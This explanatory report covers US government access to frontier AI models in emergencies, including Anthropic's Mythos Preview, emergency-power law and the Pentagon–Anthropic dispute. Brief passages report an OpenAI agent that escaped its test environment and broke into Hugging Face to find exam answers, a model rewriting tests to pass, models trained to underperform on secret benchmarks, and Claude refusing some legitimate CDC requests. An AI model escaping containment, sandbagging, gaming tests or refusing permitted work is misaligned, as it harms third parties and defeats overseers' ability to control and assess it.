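# Government Access to Frontier AI, and Secrecy About It, in Emergencies

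## What governments want to know about frontier AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing images or analysing data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review supported by more than 30 countries, uses the term this way, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026).

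Only a few companies build the leading models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI let a US government testing centre examine their unreleased models, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also build strong models, and they often publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

These companies learn what a new model can do before anyone else does. They train a model by having a computer adjust its weights over and over until it performs well on its training material. Because engineers don't write the model's abilities line by line, they have to run it to find out what it can do, and they run it on machines that the company controls. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model that brought this subject to the top of the US government in 2026, turned out to be an exceptional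 hacker although Anthropic had not trained it for hacking, so an official who knew only the model's intended purpose could not have predicted the skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Outsiders rely on what the company publishes and the tests it permits. To assess Mythos Preview in June 2026, the research group Epoch AI had to gather scores from about fifteen public and company tests, reading some of the scores off published charts.

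An evaluation is a structured test of a model. In one common form, "capture the flag", the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop people from using a model for harm. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, such as a cleverly worded request. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that neither its developers nor its users intended. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead.

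### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but chose not to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had a comparable tool.

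Anthropic said that the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, meaning flaws unknown to the software's own developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. An attacker also needs an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, and the model's improvement was sharper at writing these. Carlini and colleagues gave it a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since patched. Anthropic's previous best model had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

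The counts of flaws come mostly from Anthropic and its partners. The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in this software. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they checked. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers, more than half of them without that outside check, and knew of 629 that the maintainers had patched.

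Some analysts doubt these totals. The security expert Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company withholds the details and asks for trust. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, compared the severity ratings of flaws that both Anthropic's model and the software's maintainers had rated. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses writing exploits and finding flaws separately. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. Its gain in finding flaws was unclear, because Glasswing brought a surge of spending on the search and earlier models might have found many of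 the same flaws for the same money. The raw totals are therefore a poor measure of the danger. The jump in writing exploits is better supported, and it would matter most to an attacker.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury and warned them to prepare their defences, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Ten days later, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, even though the government was fighting the company in court after the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk", Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. By early June, the President had signed two directives on AI and national security, partly because of the new models, according to R&D World (2026). One of them,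 Executive Order 14409, created a voluntary framework for the government to review the strongest models before release.

Anthropic meanwhile expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

### The agencies involved

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, describes the NSA's hacking expertise as among the deepest in government. Under the executive order, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold.

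The civilian tester is a centre in the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

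The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office of a few dozen people, works on the government's cyber defence policy and reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order. Its head, Sean Cairncross, has also gained influence over the AI testers at CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISSI officials will answer to him and to the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

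Who tests a model affects who learns the results. Horizon notes that OpenAI and others argued for evaluation by a civilian agency rather than the NSA. The United Kingdom has a civilian evaluator, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which it set up in its science ministry in November 2023. The institute had tested more than 30 models by the time it published its first report on trends. Before that report, it had shared results mainly with government and AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It was still publishing new findings in late October 2026.

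### Five kinds of information

These agencies want five kinds of information: what a model can do, the dangerous results it has produced, safety findings, test methods and thresholds, and weights and training methods. The kinds differ in who could use them to do harm and who needs them to prevent it.

Evaluations show what a model can do. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had finished it. The practice network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would break into a well-defended system. A criminal can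 learn from such a result which model is worth stealing or tricking, and a rival government can learn how far American companies have got, but neither can use the score itself to attack anything. People who run networks, such as those at banks and hospitals, can use it to judge how quickly they must now install patches.

A list of unpatched flaws is much closer to a weapon. A skilled attacker could use it directly, and with a model like Mythos Preview an unskilled one might too. Only the maintainers of each program, and then the users who install the repair, can prevent the harm. Anthropic tells the maintainers privately and publishes a hash, a code computed from the full description of the flaw, for everyone else. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but when Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the text has not changed (Anthropic,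 *About this dashboard*, 2026). Outsiders can therefore know that a secret exists, when Anthropic recorded it and, once the maintainer has the report, how serious it is. This approach does not work for every dangerous result. If a model designed a new poison, for example, no maintainer could issue a patch. Capability information consists of dangerous results and knowledge of what a model can do.

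A safety finding is evidence that a model, its safeguards or its developer's procedures fail or may fail. In a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government published a general finding that testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they had examined. Some testers had looked for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's protections. Anthropic published another finding in May when it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview.

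How much a safety finding helps an attacker depends on its detail. Anyone with an account can use the exact wording of a jailbreak, but a criminal who knows only that safeguards fail learns little more than that it is worth trying. Evidence of misalignment usually gives attackers even less to copy, because the fault lies in the model's own behaviour. Many people could use safety findings to prevent harm. The developer can repair the fault, competitors can look for it in their own models, customers can delay using the model, and legislators can ask questions. Some of these people could also embarrass the company or agency that holds the finding, which gives it a motive for secrecy unrelated to attackers.

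Test methods and thresholds are the tasks that testers set, the way they score them, and the score that triggers action. The main American example is the classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) that Treasury, the NSA and other agencies are to develop for the executive order. A developer who knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them and so escape review. A foreign intelligence service that knew them could learn which abilities worry the United States, and might pick up attack techniques.

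Outside researchers also need the methods because tests can be wrong. Some commentators thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that they thought so because some results came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because scores on several tests were too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models. Epoch AI could work this out because enough of the methods and scores were public. A secret benchmark with the same defect would mislead the officials who relied on it, and few people could correct them.

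Weights are the most dangerous thing to lose, since whoever has them can run the model on their own machines, beyond the developer's monitoring, and can try to remove its safeguards by further training. Some companies publish their weights, as the Chinese firm Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, while Anthropic keeps those of Mythos Preview to itself. A competitor can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, which is called distillation. A national security memorandum of June 2026 directs the NSA's AI Security Center to help willing companies guard against distillation. Hardly anyone needs a copy of the weights to prevent harm. Government testers need to run the model, perhaps with its safeguards off, and they can do that on the developer's machines.

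The case for keeping training methods secret is more mixed, because some of them make models safer and other developers could use them. Researchers at AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly published biological models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. Secrecy about training also delays the spread of hacking skill less than it may seem to, if that skill comes with general improvements that every leading company is pursuing.

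In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the hacking ability of frontier models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). This growing threat raises the question of whether governments should keep more of the information secret, and whether to withhold it only from criminals and hostile governments or also from the maintainers, researchers, legislators and citizens who might act on it.

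## What an emergency is, and how emergency power is limited

Whether the rapid growth of AI hacking ability is an emergency depends on how the word is defined. In law and political theory, an emergency usually comes suddenly, threatens grave harm, is temporary, and cannot be handled by ordinary procedures because they are too slow or too weak. A burst dam meets all four conditions. Officials may have to seize boats and order people out of their homes before a legislature could meet, and they can return the boats a few weeks later.

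A lasting threat may be just as grave, but nobody can say when it will end, and legislators have time to pass laws about it. Terrorism is the usual example. President Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and his successors kept renewing it. President Biden renewed it in 2024 on the ground that "the terrorist threat continues", according to the notice reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*.

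An official can also declare an emergency that the facts don't support. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, gives President Trump's "National Energy Emergency" of January 2025 as an example. Trump's stated reason was that the country produced too little energy. Federal agencies have since relied on the declaration to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews, while the administration tried to block wind projects that would have added to the energy supply.

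On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency" and demanded immediate action from Congress, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*. His speech had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

### Theories of emergency power

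John Locke gave the classic defence of letting a ruler act outside the law. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he observes that legislatures do not always sit and are too large and slow for urgent business, and that no law can foresee everything. The executive therefore needs what he calls prerogative, a power to act at its own discretion for the public good, "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against ...". His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. The public good is the only limit on this power. If a ruler abuses it and no judge on earth can settle the matter, the people may "appeal to heaven", meaning they may resist. This check applies only after the abuse, and it depends on people finding out what the ruler did.

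Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, thought that law could not govern emergencies. *Political Theology* (1922) opens with "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt argues that legal rules assume a normal situation, and that no constitution can list in advance every danger that will count as extreme or everything officials may have to do about it. Somebody must therefore decide, and in his view whoever can suspend the rules is the real sovereign. Schmitt is right that nobody can describe every emergency beforehand, but a constitution can still settle who declares one, how long it lasts and who may end it.

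The Roman Republic limited emergency power. According to Ackerman (2004), *The Emergency Constitution*, the Senate could ask the two consuls, the chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. No consul could appoint himself, and a dictator served for six months at most. Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none stayed in office past the limit.

Ackerman, a Yale law professor who wrote in response to the September 2001 attacks, wants to restore the separation between using emergency power and prolonging it. Under his scheme the executive may act alone for a week if the legislature is in session and for two weeks at most if it is not. A simple majority of legislators can then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next extension, of two months, needs 60 per cent of the vote, the one after that needs 70 per cent, and every later one needs 80 per cent. Ackerman assumes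 that panic fades, so legislators who first voted for the emergency will find it easier to refuse later extensions. He also expects that a president who will soon need the opposition's votes will use the powers more mildly.

Ackerman saw that his scheme would give the government a reason to hide its mistakes, since an embarrassing fact could cost it votes to extend the emergency. He therefore proposed that opposition members hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, and that the executive give them complete and immediate access to its documents. The committees could keep sensitive details from the public, but they would have to report to their fellow legislators before each vote, in secret session if necessary. Ackerman notes that some information needs to stay secret only briefly, since news of where the police are searching is worth little to a terrorist a week later. After the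 emergency, an inquiry with an opposition majority would publish its findings within a year.

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross worries that emergency powers written into law will stay there and spread into ordinary government. He would leave the law as it is and let officials break it when they believe disaster requires it, provided they admit this openly. The public then decides how to respond. Legislators can shield the official from punishment with an act of indemnity, or prosecutors can bring charges and voters can vote the government out. Because officials cannot know the response in advance, they have a reason to break the law only when they are sure they must. The weakness of this approach is that a frightened public may approve almost anything, especially if the people who suffered are an unpopular minority.

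Other scholars reject the premise that a crisis takes government outside the law. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object to talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril. David Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), argues that judges, legislators and officials share a duty to keep emergency action open to legal challenge. He warns against "black holes", where no law applies, but considers "grey holes" worse, because their legal forms are too thin to constrain the government yet make its unchecked power look lawful. Nomi Claire Lazar, in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), argues that people's ethical values also stay the same in a crisis. In her view, order and safety weigh more for a time, but liberty and fairness still count, and officials remain accountable.

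The usual reply is that judges and legislators know too little in a crisis to second-guess the executive, as the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have argued.

### Emergency power in American law

Some constitutions let a head of state suspend rights by declaring an emergency. In the United States, the president's emergency powers come mainly from acts of Congress (Goitein, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, 2025). Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president must send Congress a proclamation, publish it, and name the statutes that he or his officials will use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026).

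The Act does not define an emergency. A declaration makes powers in other laws available, and Diamond counts nearly 100 provisions that set no meaningful condition beyond the declaration. One of them lifts limits in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry.

To keep a check on the president, Congress wrote the original Act so that the two houses could end an emergency by a joint vote he could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot bind the executive by such votes. Since then Congress has had to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and it needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

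The yearly deadline has therefore done little to end emergencies. Fortune (2019) reported 31 in force in January 2019, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reported 48 by March 2026. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Trump extended it into its 48th year with a notice of a few paragraphs, The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized". According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a separate Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, but presidents have renewed it every year since.

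Courts have been a firmer check, though only on part of the problem. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that the troops could not do without steel. No statute gave him this power, and five years earlier Congress had considered granting it and decided not to. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

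Lawyers remember the case mainly for the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who judged a president's power by what Congress had said on the subject:

- If Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the act falls in a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on events more than on legal theory.
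- If the act goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and Congress cannot remove.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. He had been the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, and he pointed to Germany's interwar constitution, which had let the president suspend basic rights. He concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them. He also warned, in a line Diamond quotes, that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Jackson's scheme works only if a court can learn what the president did, so a court can't apply any of the three categories to an order that nobody outside the executive knows about.

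On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, 6–3, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorise any tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat control transactions with other countries. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to impose tariffs. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), these reached 25 per cent on goods from Canada and Mexico and 145 per cent on some Chinese goods, with a baseline of 10 per cent on imports from all countries.

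The ruling left much of the president's emergency power alone. The majority claimed no "special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs" (quoted in Padfield, 2026, *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*) and ruled only on what the statute allowed. The tariffs had by then been in force for most of a year, because the lower courts suspended their rulings against them until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The emergencies continued after the tariffs ended. On 24 March Trump renewed the one over trade deficits, which the original order had called "large and persistent".

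Judges generally treat whether an emergency exists as a political question and decline to decide it, though there are signs of change. Diamond cites a judge in Oregon, a Trump appointee, who blocked a National Guard deployment because the president's finding was "untethered to facts". Still, courts rarely stop a president who invokes a statute that grants the power he wants.

### Three threats from AI

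One possible emergency is an attack under way tonight. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when an AI agent, a system that acts by itself over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It took about 17,000 actions over a weekend as it tried to steal login credentials, according to NDTV's *AI Is Now Fighting AI And China May Have An Edge*. The company took three days to notice the intruder and many hours to remove it, and had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*, a Greek news report. A similar attack on the computers of a country's hospitals would have all four marks of an emergency.

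Nearly every theory can cope with this case. Locke's reason for prerogative applies exactly, since no legislature can act in a weekend. Gross would let an official cut off the servers behind the attack without legal authority, provided that she said so afterwards. Under Ackerman's scheme the executive could act alone for a week or two before the legislature voted, and the Hugging Face attack shows why that vote is useful. The company announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Almost a week later OpenAI admitted that the attacker was its own agent, which had escaped from a test environment and searched for the answers to a cybersecurity exam that OpenAI had set it. If a president had blamed a foreign government on the first day, legislators voting two weeks later would have known that this was wrong.

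The need for secrecy was also short-lived. Hugging Face had to keep security holes secret until it closed them, but it soon told some 450 security professionals how the agents had behaved, to help defenders prepare for the next attack.

When AI capabilities rise month by month, no single day marks the start of the threat. Each month looks much like the last, but a year's growth in hacking ability may make it far easier to attack hospitals.

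Locke's argument does little to justify an executive acting alone, because Congress has time to legislate. Under Ackerman's system of rising majorities, an emergency declared today would need 80 per cent of the vote to continue after about seven months. By then, at the pace UK AISI estimated in February, models' hacking ability would have nearly tripled. His rule assumes that the danger recedes, so it would withdraw the powers just as the case for them grew stronger. A government could also game the rule, because once an emergency lapses, the majority needed for a new one falls back by the same steps. With a bare majority, it could hold the powers for two or three months, lose them for two, and then vote them back in, for as long as models kept improving.

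Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, worries that concern about catastrophic AI risks will make officials used to invoking emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. The National Emergencies Act would do little to stop them, since a president could renew an AI emergency each year by pointing out that the models had improved. Dyzenhaus and Lazar have the better answer for this case. If a danger is going to last, legislators can write public rules for it and courts can enforce them. But Congress may take years to pass a law, and by then the models that prompted it will be long out of date.

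One compromise is a standing law that grants temporary powers when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a certain test. Such a law limits the executive only if someone outside the executive branch can check that the event has happened. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 does not meet this condition because it is classified.

*A race with a rival state.* The United States and China each fear that the other will build the stronger AI first. Officials can argue that every month of delay is dangerous and every disclosure helps the enemy, and nobody can name an event that would end the race. Ackerman made the same complaint about the "war on terrorism". A war between states ends with a surrender or a treaty, but if a struggle has no such ending, the emergency powers it justifies have none either. He found an encouraging precedent for rivalry between states in the Cold War, when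 the Soviet Union could have destroyed American cities within minutes and still no president locked up American Communists as "enemy combatants".

Ackerman's safeguard may be weaker in this case than he hoped. He thought modern societies were too divided for 80 per cent of legislators to keep agreeing, but rivalry with China unites American politicians more than most subjects do. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65, or 84 per cent, for a bill to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. Gross's model fares worse because it suits a single, desperate breach of the law, whereas a race would call for breaches year after year. Officials who kept these breaches secret from the rival would also be keeping them from the voters who are supposed to judge them.

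The trouble with Schmitt's theory is that it covers all three cases equally well. If an emergency is whatever the sovereign decides it is, nobody can object that a race without an end date doesn't qualify. American practice has moved in the same direction. The United States has had a national emergency over American investment in rival countries' sensitive technologies, including AI, since August 2023, and Trump renewed it in 2025.

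### Securitisation

Some security scholars would say that the important step comes before any emergency is declared, when people in power present an issue as a threat to survival, so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers. The debate and disclosure of ordinary politics then no longer apply. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed this idea, called "securitisation", in the 1990s. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, applies it to frontier AI.

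RUSI points to changes of name and vocabulary, such as the British AI Safety Institute becoming the AI Security Institute. These are weak evidence, since an agency can change its name and keep doing the same work. The classified threshold and the Commerce Department's sudden order of 12 June, which cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, are better evidence. In both cases a few officials decided who may use a model, and on what terms, by criteria that outsiders could not see. RUSI expects this to lead to less public debate, allies who look for their own suppliers, and companies that have to bargain with the government one at a time, which leaves each of them easier to pressure.

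The idea of securitisation explains how decisions move out of ordinary politics, but it cannot show whether the threat is exaggerated. RUSI accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention, and the Hugging Face attack supports that view. Alarming language does not always take an issue out of ordinary politics. Sanders used the strongest words available to get Congress to act. The libertarian Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* argues that he may have made a real emergency harder to recognise. That is a fair worry, but his public speech asked for more debate and legislation.

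European law shows that a government can treat AI as a serious danger and still make its own powers public. As RUSI notes, the EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, and the articles that give it these powers are published.

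## How a government can get access to a company's models

The United States has no federal statute that, like the EU's, lets an agency demand information about any general-purpose model. Officials instead rely on agreements with the companies, purchasing contracts, and older laws that Congress wrote with factories and foreign enemies in mind. How far they need to go depends on which of at least five degrees of access they want.

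### Degrees of access

The lowest degree of access is reading the developer's reports on such things as a model's test scores and how the company protects the weights. That is enough for officials to issue a warning like the one Bessent and Powell gave the banks in April. But a report covers only what the developer looked for and chose to include.

Querying a model means sending it requests and getting answers, as a customer does. This lets officials check the developer's claims for themselves and put the model to work, for example by having it search government software for flaws. But the model's safeguards still apply and can interfere with officials' work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and other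 companies to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Even a short delay of this kind could matter in the first days of an epidemic.

Testing a model with its safeguards removed shows officials what it could do for someone who had jailbroken or stolen it. A model that refuses to design an attack may still be capable of designing one. This degree of access gives the best estimate of a threat, and it also gives the government any dangerous results. The developer can still end the test at any time.

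A government that holds a model's weights can keep using the model even if the company objects or goes bankrupt, but this also gives spies another copy to steal. The Pentagon's use of Claude came close to this arrangement. Since March 2025 it had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Once a model was in place, Anthropic could not see the military's requests, alter the model or shut it down.

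The highest degree of access is directing how a model is used. A government might order the company to serve hospitals first, cut off certain customers, drop its terms of use or train a new version. Having the weights does not by itself give a government this power. The Pentagon ran Claude where Anthropic could not access it, but its contracts still barred two uses, and the dispute over those uses became the biggest so far between the US government and an AI company.

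### Voluntary testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, gets access to models with the developers' consent. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the centre can test models before and after release, that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and that testing may take place in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

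These tests require only the company's agreement, and a company that refuses breaks no law. The executive order of 2 June asks developers for up to 30 days' early access, which is also voluntary. Gold reports for CNN, in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier draft asked for 90 days.

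Access by consent works well as long as both the government and the company want the model tested, but it fails in the case that worries officials most, when a developer has a dangerous model and a reason to hide it.

### Reporting duties

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could steer industry towards military needs. One section lets the president demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, and makes wilful refusal a crime. If a company asks for its information to be kept confidential, the government may publish it only if the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence.

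President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required reports on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which is 100 trillion trillion. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Developers had to tell the government about their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and what their safety tests had found.

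The threshold was public, so a company could work out whether the order covered it, and outsiders could make a fair guess. But it measured the effort that went into a model rather than what the model could do. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 measures what a model can do, but it is classified, so companies can't work out for themselves whether they are covered, and outsiders can't make a fair guess.

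Some critics thought the order stretched the Act too far. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, objected that the order seemed to bind developers that had no contract with the government. It also complained that emergency powers "are meant to be temporary" and that nobody could tell how this one would end. The Act's reporting power does not depend on a declared emergency, which strengthens the complaint, because the duty would not lapse when an emergency ended. The group asked the government for its reasons in November 2023 and sued two months later after receiving no answer, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024). The duty lasted fifteen months, until President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had not yet finished the detailed rule.

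### Compulsory orders

The same Act also lets the president require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for the national defence, and to perform it ahead of its other work. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and he need not declare an emergency first. In practice an agency places a "rated" order, which the company may refuse only on certain grounds. Wilful disobedience can bring a fine or up to a year in prison. If complying delays other customers' orders, those customers cannot sue the company for damages. In March 2020 Trump used this power to make General Motors produce ventilators for Covid patients.

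An order for an existing model would be the easiest to defend. If hackers were attacking hospitals, the government could probably require a developer to give the hospitals' defenders server capacity ahead of its other customers.

Forcing a developer to drop its terms of use would be harder. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale", or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its limits on use are among those terms. The government could answer that it wants the same software with a few sentences removed from the contract, and that Anthropic has already rewritten those sentences once for the military.

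An order to alter the model, by training it to stop refusing certain tasks, would have the weakest legal basis. The Act covers which orders come first and how goods and services are allocated, and it does not clearly let officials redesign a product. The company would also argue that its choices about how a model should behave are speech protected by the First Amendment. The Act exempts employment contracts, so the engineers could resign, and a government that suspected the company of wanting to sabotage its models would be relying on the company's own staff to retrain them. No court has decided whether the Act allows such an order, because officials have threatened to issue one but have not done so.

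### Emergency economic powers and seizure

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump used for his tariffs, lets a president who has declared an emergency block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Courts read "interest" broadly, and AI companies have foreign customers and investors, so the government might be able to apply the Act to them. But the Act is much better suited to keeping a model away from foreigners than to letting the government use it. The president can take ownership of property under the Act only if the United States is at war or under attack, and then only property of foreigners involved in the war or attack. The Commerce Department based its 12 June order on export-control law instead.

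Outright seizure has the narrowest legal basis. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that the president could not take over steel mills without a statute, and in 1953 Congress let his power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act expire. One surviving law lets him take possession of a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces, but a court would have to decide whether a data centre counts as a plant. The Constitution would also require the government to pay fair compensation, which would be enormous for a company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars.

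Officials could copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the public might see no sign that anything had been taken. Secretly seizing a model would therefore be much easier than secretly seizing a steel mill, and the company would be the only party outside the government in a position to challenge it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

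In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials in a series of emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks, where a mistake could be grave. He also wrote that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

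Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential.

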